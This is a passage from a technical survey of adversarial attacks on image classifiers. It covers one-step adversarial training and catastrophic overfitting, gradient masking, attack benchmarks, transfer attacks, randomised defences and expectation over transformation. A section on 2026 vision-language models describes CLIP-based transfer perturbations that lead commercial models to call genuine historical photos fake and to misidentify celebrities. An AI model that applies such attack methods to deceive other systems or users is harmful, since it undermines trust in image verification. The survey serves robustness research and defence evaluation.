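| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

One-step training seemed to make Inception v3 almost immune, with an error rate under attack only 4.6 points higher than on clean pictures. Adding a random step before the gradient step, as R+FGSM does, removed most of that protection. The random step caused more errors than a second gradient step did, so the gradient at the original picture was a worse guide than a random direction.

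The loss around the pictures was steeper than in the ordinary network (the average gradient length was 0.17 compared with 0.10), but the gradient pointed in a poor direction for an attack. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. For about 80% of pictures, Tramèr and colleagues found no harmful direction aligned with the gradient at budgets of 10/256 and above. For most of the others they found more than 90 such directions at right angles to one another.

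Training on the stronger one-step attack does not necessarily help. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM images. It was over 90% accurate on such images but 18.0% accurate under 20 steps of PGD.

One-step training can also fail through label leaking, which Alexey Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016. Networks trained on FGSM images sometimes classify those images more accurately than clean ones. This happens because FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, and the perturbation can be a simple pattern that depends on that label. For the linear cat detector of the previous section, FGSM subtracts the same pattern, ε times the signs of the weights, from every cat picture and adds it to every other picture. A network that learns to recognise the pattern can classify the picture from the pattern alone.

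Kurakin and colleagues avoided the leak by computing the perturbation from the least likely class, which does not depend on the correct label. The adversarially trained Inception v3 in the table is their network, so its weakness came from the misleading gradient and not from leaked labels.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training often works for a while and then fails suddenly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within one or a few epochs (passes through the training pictures), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) reported that accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10.

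To examine that epoch more closely, Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. From then on, the network was training on pictures that had been changed in a nearly harmless way, which explains why its clean accuracy improved. The network tended to lose robustness first on the pictures with the smallest logit margins.

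Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed 44% to 46% accurate under PGD throughout the collapse. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the network back to the robust weights.

This explains why the network does not recover, but not why the weights leave the robust region. Pan suggests that the weights drift at random along directions that barely affect the training loss. But these measurements come from plain FGSM training, which fits that suggestion badly because Pan finds a steady bias in its drift.

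Other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training images and the network learns to respond to it. On this account, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as if it were such a pattern, much as in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, but this could equally be a result of the collapse or its cause.

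*SORA* (2026) sorts the proposed fixes into random starts, regularisation (an extra penalty in the training loss) and adaptive step sizes. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty training methods, using the same network design and schedule and no extra data. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Main idea | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack (± standard deviation) | Training time, seconds |
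|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-AT | Plain FGSM images | 42.49% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | Larger random start | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | Penalty if the gradient differs between nearby points | 52.87% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 |
| ELLE | Penalty on local curvature | 47.19% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 |
| LIET | Removal of label information | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
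| PGD-AT-WA | Multi-step images, averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |

Plain FGSM training scores well above zero here because Pan and Yao kept the weights from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on separate images, usually one before the collapse. Even with this selection, some methods' results depend heavily on chance. For example, ELLE's average and spread would fit two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. LIET removes label information, and its good result is consistent with leaked labels contributing to the problem.

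Pan's own fix measures accuracy under PGD on separate images after each epoch, and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. Combined with a penalty on differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images, this reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as multi-step training, in roughly half the time. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it.

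The evidence for the reset itself is weaker than these counts suggest, because only one of the four runs triggered it. It clearly mattered in that run, where the network finished at 50.61%. When Pan raised the threshold from 8 to 10 points, the reset came an epoch later and the network finished at 7.94%. The method also fails for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too.

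### Confident networks and rounding errors

Rounding errors can also make a gradient misleading, as they did for the network with very large logits in the previous section.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in undefended classifiers. They trained six classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then tried to make them classify blank bubbles as marked and marked bubbles as blank. Some of the networks were extremely confident because the task had two classes and the images were simple.

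For one picture, the ResNet-20 network produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax function gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the smallest number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The computer rounded it to zero and the other probability to exactly 1. Every term of the cross-entropy gradient was then zero, so the gradient for every pixel was zero too. For a similar picture with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is large enough for a sign step.

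The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ballot pictures that ResNet-20 still classified correctly after each attack. This version of the network was also trained on faint and partial marks. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can turn any picture into any other, so a working attack must reduce this percentage to 0.

| Attack | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | 72.1 | 75.1 | 66.8 | 48.0 |
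| PGD | Cross-entropy | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | Cross-entropy | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| APGD | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 30.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| APGD | Logit margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The identical figures for PGD and the momentum attack suggest that both left about a sixth of the pictures unchanged. In a separate test on 1,000 pictures, Mahmood and colleagues found that 179, a similar share, had an all-zero gradient at PGD's first step. Momentum can't help with such pictures because it only accumulates the gradients from each step, which are all zero.

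APGD did worse as its budget grew, probably because its first steps, which are as wide as the permitted region, carried the image into areas where the network was again certain of the correct label and the gradient vanished. Using the logit margin as the loss avoids this problem because it does not involve softmax.

The failed attacks were not always misleading. Another ResNet-20, trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, was 100% accurate under cross-entropy APGD at every budget. Under the margin loss, its accuracy was still 100% at 8/255 and 92.1% at 32/255, and fell to zero only with the unlimited budget. It was therefore robust to small changes, at least against these attacks, but the cross-entropy results alone could not have shown that.

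Gradients can lose accuracy well before they reach zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, multiply the logits by a factor c before computing the cross-entropy loss and ask which c gives the smallest relative error. While the label is still correct, their upper bound on the error is

e_max / ( c (1 − p_c) · |∇_x(z_(2) − z_(1))| )

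Here e_max is the precision limit of the number format, about 10⁻⁷ for 32 bits, and p_c is the probability of the top class after scaling. The best factor makes c(1 − p_c) as large as possible. With two classes whose logits differ by Δ, writing c = t/Δ turns this quantity into

(t/Δ) / (1 + eᵗ),

which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. For a gap of 20, the unscaled value is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the best scaled value about 0.014, nearly seven million times larger.

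An earlier version of the method set t = 1, which in this example gives a value only 3% below the maximum. That helps explain why, across 15 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the exact calculation never lowered the measured accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with t = 1.

Scaling made a large difference on one of these networks, Neural Level Sets. Its accuracy was 79.12% under a 100-step attack with ordinary cross-entropy, 40.12% with scaled cross-entropy and 39.77% under AutoAttack. On most of the others, scaling lowered accuracy by one to three points. Yu and colleagues attribute the whole effect to rounding errors, but scaling also changes how much weight each wrong class has in the gradient, which could account for the smaller drops. Scaling doesn't always bring the attack close to AutoAttack. A network trained with MMA was 47.05% accurate under the scaled loss and 39.76% under AutoAttack.

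### More steps or more starting points

An attack with too few steps can fail to reveal that a network has completely lost its robustness. After catastrophic overfitting, Pan's networks reached 86% accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD defeated them. The three-step attack could change each pixel by at most 6/255, although the limit was 8/255, and it relied on gradients that training had made useless near the original picture.

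Running the same attack for more than ten steps adds little on healthy networks. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the LIET network's accuracy was 56.69% after 10 steps of PGD, 56.12% after 20 and 55.97% after 50. AutoAttack lowered it by another six points, to 49.99%. For SSAT, another one-step training method, accuracy was 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD. The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. LIET was more accurate than multi-step training with averaged weights under 50-step PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack.

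Trying new starting points is often a better use of computation than taking extra steps, as work by Scionis and colleagues on minimum-norm attacks shows. They had a program divide a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network) among several attacks, each with optional random restarts and target classes. With the largest allowance, 12,000 queries per picture, the program gave 8,700 to restarts for the L-infinity norm. For L2, it gave 4,000 to restarts and 4,700 to runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

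### Comparisons over many networks

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but their tests differ in their settings and in how much computation each attack receives. *AttackBench* (2024) compares gradient attacks under the same limit on forward and backward passes. It also reports faults in existing code that kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all. Some published rankings may therefore reflect the quality of the code more than that of the method.

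AttackBench scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks in the test. Taking the smallest harmful perturbation that any attack found for each picture gives a curve of robust accuracy against budget, called the attack frontier, and each attack has a curve of its own. The optimality score is

(R − A) / (R − F),

where A is the area under the attack's curve, F is the area under the frontier, and R is the network's clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. With a clean accuracy of 0.9 and a frontier that reaches zero at a budget of 20, R is 18. If F is 8 and A is 9, the attack scores 90%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the test did better, because the true smallest perturbations are unknown.

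Scionis and colleagues used this score to build mixtures of attacks, repeatedly adding the run that gained the most optimality per query. The candidates came from seven minimum-norm methods, including DDN and the minimum-norm version of APGD. They tuned the mixture for each norm on 17 defended networks, then compared the mixtures with AutoAttack on 13 other networks, using 1,000 images per network. The table gives the results for mixtures of 12,000 queries; the last two columns use one standard budget per dataset and norm.

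| Norm | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Mean optimality, mixture | Mixture at least as strong over the whole curve | Mixture at least as strong at the standard budget | Mean robust accuracy at the standard budget, mixture minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

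The mixture's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest for L2. On one ImageNet network, accuracy was 15.5% under the mixture and 20.3% under AutoAttack. For L-infinity at the standard budget, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger.

The whole-curve scores somewhat favour the mixtures. The frontier and the mixtures come from the same pool of attacks, which does not include AutoAttack. AutoAttack also works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below one of these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

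The two methods also used different amounts of computation. A mixture uses all its allotted queries on every picture, whereas AutoAttack stops as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. AutoAttack's average number of queries per picture ranged across the 13 networks from 192 to 6,691 for L-infinity and from 372 to 7,006 for L2. It therefore achieved its small lead for L-infinity with fewer queries than the 12,000-query mixture. For L2, a 4,000-query mixture matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks at the standard budget, including those on which AutoAttack used far more queries.

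Mixtures perform about as well on new networks as on the networks used to tune them. For every norm and every amount of computation, mean optimality on the 13 new networks was within 0.4 points of that on the 17 used for tuning. Rankings of single loss functions vary much more between networks. Yu and colleagues found that the logit margin was stronger than cross-entropy on 12 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 but weaker on all five MNIST networks.

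The most dependable rule for white-box attacks is that several well-chosen gradient steps are stronger than one. Two steps were stronger than one on every ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Exceptions can be a sign of faulty gradients, which explain why a random step did more damage than a gradient step on Inception v3 and why FGSM beat APGD on the ballot network with an unlimited budget.

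## Why does the ranking of attacks change when the attacker cannot see the target network?

A transfer attack uses gradients from one network, the source, to attack another, the target. The method that works best on the source can work worst on the target. Dong and colleagues made adversarial images on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and tested them on three other ImageNet networks. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each network mislabelled. All four had labelled the original images correctly.

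| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM, 10 steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM fooled the source network every time, but FGSM fooled each of the three target networks more often. Adding momentum to I-FGSM roughly doubled its success rate on the targets and left its results on the source unchanged.

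### Why a perturbation transfers at all

The usual explanation is that networks trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Accurate networks all approximate the same true division of pictures into classes, so a direction that leads out of a class in one network often does so in another. CIFAR-10 results in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) fit this account. FGSM images made using a DenseNet with 94.2% clean accuracy fooled a ResNet-20 72.0% of the time, while those made using LeNet, an older design with 76.9% accuracy, fooled it 29.0% of the time.

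The similarity between two networks' boundaries is the same in both directions, so it cannot fully explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. With a five-step attack on ImageNet, images made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Depth also matters. On MNIST, FGSM images from a network with no hidden layers fooled deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time, while those from a network with eight hidden layers fooled shallower ones 29% to 31% of the time.

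Wu and colleagues attribute part of this to noise in the source's gradient. A simple model shows how such noise would work. Split the gradients of the source A and the target B into a shared part s and a part specific to each network:

g_A = s + n_A and g_B = s + n_B

The specific part n_A is part of the gradient of the source's loss, so following it helps the attacker on the source but has no effect on the target. If the specific parts are at right angles to the shared part s and to each other, and the squared length of each is r times that of s, the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 1/(1 + r). With r = 24, this is 0.04.

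Wu and colleagues illustrated the split on one picture, with ResNet-34 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the target. They averaged the source's gradient over 1,000 noisy copies of the picture to estimate the shared direction, then took the part of the original gradient at right angles to that average. A small move in either direction changed ResNet-34's label. Moving in the averaged direction also changed DenseNet-121's label easily, but even a large move in the other direction left it correct.

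### Why more steps can reduce transfer

The belief that one-step attacks transfer best goes back to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). The researchers trained two Inception v3 networks from different random starting weights and counted only the adversarial images that fooled the first. The second network mislabelled 56% of these images when they were made with FGSM, 46% with the basic iterative method and 13% with an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class. The researchers suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the first network's particular weights, and recommended one-step attacks for an attacker who cannot see the target.

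That comparison favoured FGSM because it fooled the source network less often, so its harder pictures were filtered out. Over all pictures, the second network's error rates were 52% for FGSM and 51% for the basic iterative method. A clearer gap remained, 28% against 17%, when an error counted only if the correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses.

Dong and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the networks' decision boundaries, which can be similar overall but differ in small regions near a picture. In such a region, one network gives a wrong label and others do not. I-FGSM tends to stop there, while momentum can carry the search through. As Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success against the target networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high.

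They also mention a less interesting reason: steps that change direction less often produce a longer perturbation. With their step size of ε/T, a pixel value that reverses direction ends up short of the limit ε, while FGSM moves every value by the full ε.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that this matters. Their steps could add up to more than the budget, with pixel values clipped at the limit. Five-step attacks then transferred better than one-step attacks between most pairs of ImageNet networks, except from VGG networks to ResNets and DenseNets. A run of 100 smaller steps, which allowed four times as much total movement, did better still. The success rate rose from 58.7% to 62.2% for attacks from DenseNet-121 on VGG-13, and from 15.9% to 24.1% in the other direction. The two runs used different random samples of pictures, so small differences between them could be due to chance,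 but the comparison shows no sign that extra steps hurt transfer.

### What the attacker gains by averaging

If the noise is specific to one source gradient, averaging several gradients should remove much of it. In the simple model, averaging m gradients with the same shared part and unrelated specific parts raises the cosine similarity with the target's gradient to

1 / √((1 + r)(1 + r/m))

An attacker who cannot see the target network can use gradients from surrogate networks instead. Each network's gradient can be modelled as a part shared by all the networks plus a part specific to that network, where r is the ratio of the specific part's squared length to the shared part's. With r = 24, the cosine similarity between one surrogate gradient and the target's gradient is about 0.04, and averaging m = 20 surrogate gradients raises it to 0.13. It can never exceed 0.20, because the attacker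 cannot average out the part specific to the target. The gain is smaller in practice, since the surrogates' specific parts are partly alike and averaging cancels less of them.

Wu and colleagues took five steps, at each one averaging the source network's gradient over 20 copies of the image with random noise added. This used 100 gradient calls, the same number as the plain attack, which took 100 steps. Averaging raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% when the source was DenseNet-121 and the target was ResNet-152, and from 14.3% to 33.5% when the source was VGG-13 and the target was the same. The amount of noise needs tuning, because too little leaves the gradient rough and too much makes the average reflect the loss too far from the image.

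*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that more Gaussian noise makes this method's averaged gradient change more slowly from one point to the next. The evidence that smoother gradients improve transfer is experimental. VMI-FGSM combines the same idea with momentum. In tests by Wang and He, adversarial images made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 71.7% of the time with VMI-FGSM, compared with 43.6% with MI-FGSM. Both attacks fooled Inception v3 itself 100% of the time, so a white-box test would have shown no difference in success rate.

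An attacker with several networks can average their outputs and attack the average. Dong and colleagues did this with three networks and tested the images on a fourth, holding out each of four networks in turn. I-FGSM now beat FGSM on every held-out network. With Inception v3 as the target, FGSM succeeded 45.7% of the time, I-FGSM 72.1% and MI-FGSM 87.9%. This is good evidence that I-FGSM overfits to a single source network. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial image to training a network, with the source networks as the training data. By that comparison, more optimisation is safer when there are more source networks. For MI-FGSM, averaging the logits (87.9%) worked better than averaging the probabilities (83.3%) or the losses (81.9%).

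The attacker can also resize, shift, rotate or distort the image and average the gradients from the transformed copies. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats each transformation followed by the source network as one member of an implicit ensemble. Averaging keeps what the members' gradients share and suppresses the rest. Copies that look different to a person can still produce nearly the same response in the network's first layers, which makes their gradients redundant. Because using more copies can improve an attack by itself, Liu and colleagues argue that comparisons should use the same number of copies for every method.

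### A common test for transfer attacks

Papers on transfer attacks often use different sources, targets and baselines. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a review of more than a hundred such attacks, with a benchmark that tests them under common settings. The attacker makes the adversarial images on ResNet-50, unless a method requires another source, starting from 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The budget is the usual 16/255, and untargeted attacks run for ten steps. The benchmark tests the images on ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (a newer design that splits the picture into patches) and five defences.

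The table shows success rates, in per cent, for six of the attacks. MEF searches for images around which the loss stays high in every direction, and OPS combines random transformations with random noise. HGD is a defence that cleans the image with a trained denoiser before classification. Wang and colleagues include the source network in their averages, which inflates the results of attacks that overfit to it, so the average in the last column excludes it.

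| Attack | What it averages over | ResNet-50 (source) | ViT, a transformer | HGD, a defence | Mean of the 12 other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Nothing | 49.2 | 11.9 | 8.8 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | Nothing | 99.6 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | Earlier steps | 99.9 | 14.5 | 17.9 | 33.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | Earlier steps, neighbouring points | 99.6 | 31.9 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| MEF | Neighbouring points | 99.3 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 75.7 |
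| OPS | Transformed copies with noise | 99.8 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 90.4 |

FGSM still transfers better than I-FGSM under these settings, but every averaging attack in the table beats both. Averaging over source networks also helps. Using four convolutional networks instead of ResNet-50 alone more than doubled the momentum attack's success on each of the four transformers, for example from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. On an adversarially trained network, the same change raised success only from 40.6% to 43.4%.

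Ten of the 21 gradient attacks listed after VMI-FGSM have a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which papers introduced new attacks without testing them against the strongest existing ones. Their comparison fixes the number of steps but not the amount of computation. VMI-FGSM computes about 21 gradients per step, while some of the ten compute only one. This difference doesn't explain all ten results, though, because three of the attacks also score below MI-FGSM, which computes one gradient per step.

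Targeted attacks transfer far less easily than untargeted ones. When Wang and colleagues ran the basic attack for 300 steps, averaging over several source networks, it produced the target label on the transformers at most 0.9% of the time. Better methods narrow the gap. L2T, which learns a suitable combination of transformations at each step, had success rates of 41.5% to 93.6% on the same transformers with ResNet-50 as its only source network.

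### Vision-language models in 2026

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in text. The companies behind most of the leading ones keep the weights secret, so an outside attacker has to rely on transfer or queries. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested six models in use in spring 2026 with deliberately basic methods. Their sources were several public CLIP encoders, networks that turn pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. The attack solves

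maximise Σ_f cos( f(x + δ), f(target) ) subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

where f runs over the encoders and the target is another picture or a text. They used PGD with 15,000 steps, a budget of 8/255 and random alterations of the image at each step. The attack therefore averages over both networks and altered copies.

In one experiment, they moved eight photographs of well-documented historical events towards the text "fake news" and asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic. In a second experiment, they made 90 images by moving photographs of ten celebrities towards one another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were left out of the second experiment because they decline to identify people. The Gemini results come from Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in the first experiment and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the second.

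| Model | Called the event fake | Failed to name the real person | Named the attacker's chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

Transferred perturbations still fool large commercial models, but the attack has limits. In the celebrity test, targeted success was close to zero at a budget of 4/255. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed a budget of 32/255, probably because the models read the text. Even at 8/255, an attentive person can sometimes see the changes. Extra steps improved the attack up to about 10,000 steps and made little difference after that, except for a slight decline on Gemini, so overfitting was a minor problem for this attack.

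Zhang and colleagues think the perturbations transfer because they contain recognisable features of the target concept. When they started from random pixels and optimised towards the text "Elon Musk is smoking", the resulting image contained a figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words. Any model that has learned the same concepts could respond to such features, even if its decision boundaries differ.

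### What this means for testing a defence

Designers sometimes test a defence by making adversarial images on an undefended network and counting how many the defended network still labels correctly. This measures how well the attack transfers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, HGD labelled 94.1% of the images correctly under I-FGSM and 1.9% under OPS, with the same source network and budget.

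The same mistake appeared in early work on adversarial training. Because iterative attacks transferred poorly, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that their one-step training gave indirect protection against attackers without access to the network. Tramèr and colleagues then found that perturbations computed on undefended networks often fooled networks trained this way. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds images made on other networks to the training data. A network trained with it won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. By 2020, as they note in an update to their paper, a better transfer attack had cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet network to 22% at a budget of 16/255. To measure the defence itself, a designer has to run the attack on the complete defended classifier, including any denoising or averaging.

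## What does averaging do to a classifier's gradient?

To attack a classifier that averages, the attacker needs the gradient of the average, which is the average of the gradients. If f_1 to f_M are the members' scores for one class, then

∇ (1/M) Σ_k f_k(x) = (1/M) Σ_k ∇f_k(x)

The members of the average can be separate networks, or one network applied to altered copies of the image or run with different weights. If their gradients cancel, the average becomes less sensitive to the pixels, and some adversarial images can disappear. If the defender draws members at random, the attacker gets a noisy estimate of the gradient, but the random draw doesn't remove the adversarial images. If the defender replaces averaging with a vote or a median, the attacker's gradient can also be zero or keep changing direction.

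### When the members' slopes cancel

A member's lead is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. This is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so the member labels the picture correctly when its lead is positive. Suppose two members' leads depend linearly on two pixel values, with slopes (1, 3) and (1, −3). With an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker can lower either lead by 4ε. The average has slopes (1, 0), so its lead falls by at most ε. If both members have a lead of 2 on a picture, an attacker can make either one fail once the budget exceeds 0.5, but can make the average fail only once the budget exceeds 2. Because the leads are linear, no attack within the budget can lower them further, so the average's extra robustness is real.

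If two classifiers have slopes of (1, 3) and (1, 2.8), their average has slopes of (1, 2.9), and its lead can fall by up to 3.9ε. This is the same as the mean of the largest falls for the two members, 4ε and 3.8ε.

The gain therefore depends on how alike the gradients are. If M gradients all have length G and every pair has cosine similarity c, their average has length

G √( (1 + (M − 1)c) / M )

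Averaging eight members with unrelated gradients (c = 0) reduces the gradient's length to 0.35G. With c = 0.5, the length falls only to 0.75G, and adding more members cannot bring it below 0.71G. The remainder is the part that all the gradients share, which also lets attacks transfer between networks.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to reduce c by penalising the cosine similarity between the members' loss gradients during training. They reasoned that members whose gradients point in different directions would share fewer adversarial perturbations. Their tests used transfer attacks.

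In a real network, slopes that cancel at the picture need not cancel a step away. Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, and let the two leads be

2 + a + 3b − b² and 2 + a − 3b − b²

Their average is 2 + a − b², with slopes (1, 0) at the original picture. Based on those slopes, the label should hold up to a budget of 2, but changing a by −1 and b by 1 brings the average lead to zero. Each member alone would fail at a budget of about 0.45, so averaging has roughly doubled the safe distance, while the estimate from the gradient is more than four times as large as a single member's safe distance. PGD started at the original picture would never move b, because its slope there is exactly zero. From a random start with b slightly off zero, PGD moves b outwards and reaches a picture that gets the wrong label.

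*TRS* (2021) makes this point for decision boundaries, which can lie arbitrarily close together even when the members' gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. Its theorems guarantee low transfer between members only if the members are also smooth, so that their gradients change slowly from point to point. According to *LOTOS* (2024), a training method that both smoothed the members and separated their gradients did better than earlier methods that only separated the gradients. The same caution applies to *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020), which proves that gradients cancel completely in an idealised Bayesian network. Its theorem covers the gradient only at the pictures themselves, not at the points around them.

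### Why a small gradient does not stop FGSM

A sign step ignores the size of each slope, so averaging can shrink a gradient a thousandfold without shrinking the perturbation. Whether the step does any damage depends on why the gradient is small. In the linear example, the second slope is zero because changing that pixel value has no effect on the average. A gradient can also be small because the classifier is confident. In that case, the lead may still fall quickly when the attacker changes the pixels, and the sign step lowers it as well as before. Measurements of shrinking gradients, which Carbone and colleagues present for Bayesian networks, are therefore weak evidence of robustness on their own. The size of a slope matters when the computer rounds it to zero or when random noise is larger than the slope.

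### Noise from random draws

A defence that draws new random numbers for each prediction gives the attacker a different gradient every time. Suppose that the slope for one pixel value has a mean equal to a tenth of its standard deviation. If the noise is roughly normal, the average of n draws has the wrong sign with probability

Φ(−0.1 √n),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last row of the table gives the effect of a sign step on a linear score, as a share of its effect without noise, if every pixel value has the same ratio of slope to noise.

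| Draws per step | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong signs | 46% | 38% | 33% | 16% | 2% |
| Share of the noise-free effect | 8% | 25% | 35% | 68% | 95% |

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the attack that takes this average. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe it for a classifier f that first applies a random transformation t to the picture. The attacker targets the expected output and estimates its gradient from k new draws at each step:

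∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ_i ∇f(t_i(x))

One defence that Athalye and colleagues attacked was stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of the values inside the network to zero. Its designers had tested it against an attack with a single gradient step. By averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step, Athalye and colleagues reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. They also had to correct gradients that had become extremely large through division by numbers close to zero, so the drop in accuracy was not due to EOT alone.

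The attacker needs to draw new random transformations at each step. One defence randomly resizes and pads ImageNet pictures. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of patterns, which left it 32.8% accurate. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfitted to those patterns. Drawing from the full distribution reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

Ten draws can be enough even though the table shows many wrong signs, because noise also averages out over steps. With one draw per step, a pixel value would move the right way in about 54 steps out of 100, so it would drift in the right direction. Momentum makes better use of the draws by adding up the gradients before taking the sign. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) combines momentum with EOT and reports higher success than APGD or the ordinary momentum attack against two randomised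 CIFAR-10 defences.

The number of draws an attack needs varies with the defence. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more than ten per step against Bayesian networks. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers that average over copies of the image with Gaussian noise added, and found no substantial gain beyond 128 draws.

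Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) present a harder case in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. Their defence applies a random sequence of transformations to each of 20 copies of an image and averages the predicted probabilities. They measured how much the gradient's signs vary between single draws and got 0.97, on a scale where 1 is pure chance. This implies that a single draw disagrees with the majority sign at least 41% of the time. Under their strongest attack, accuracy began to level off only after more than a thousand steps.

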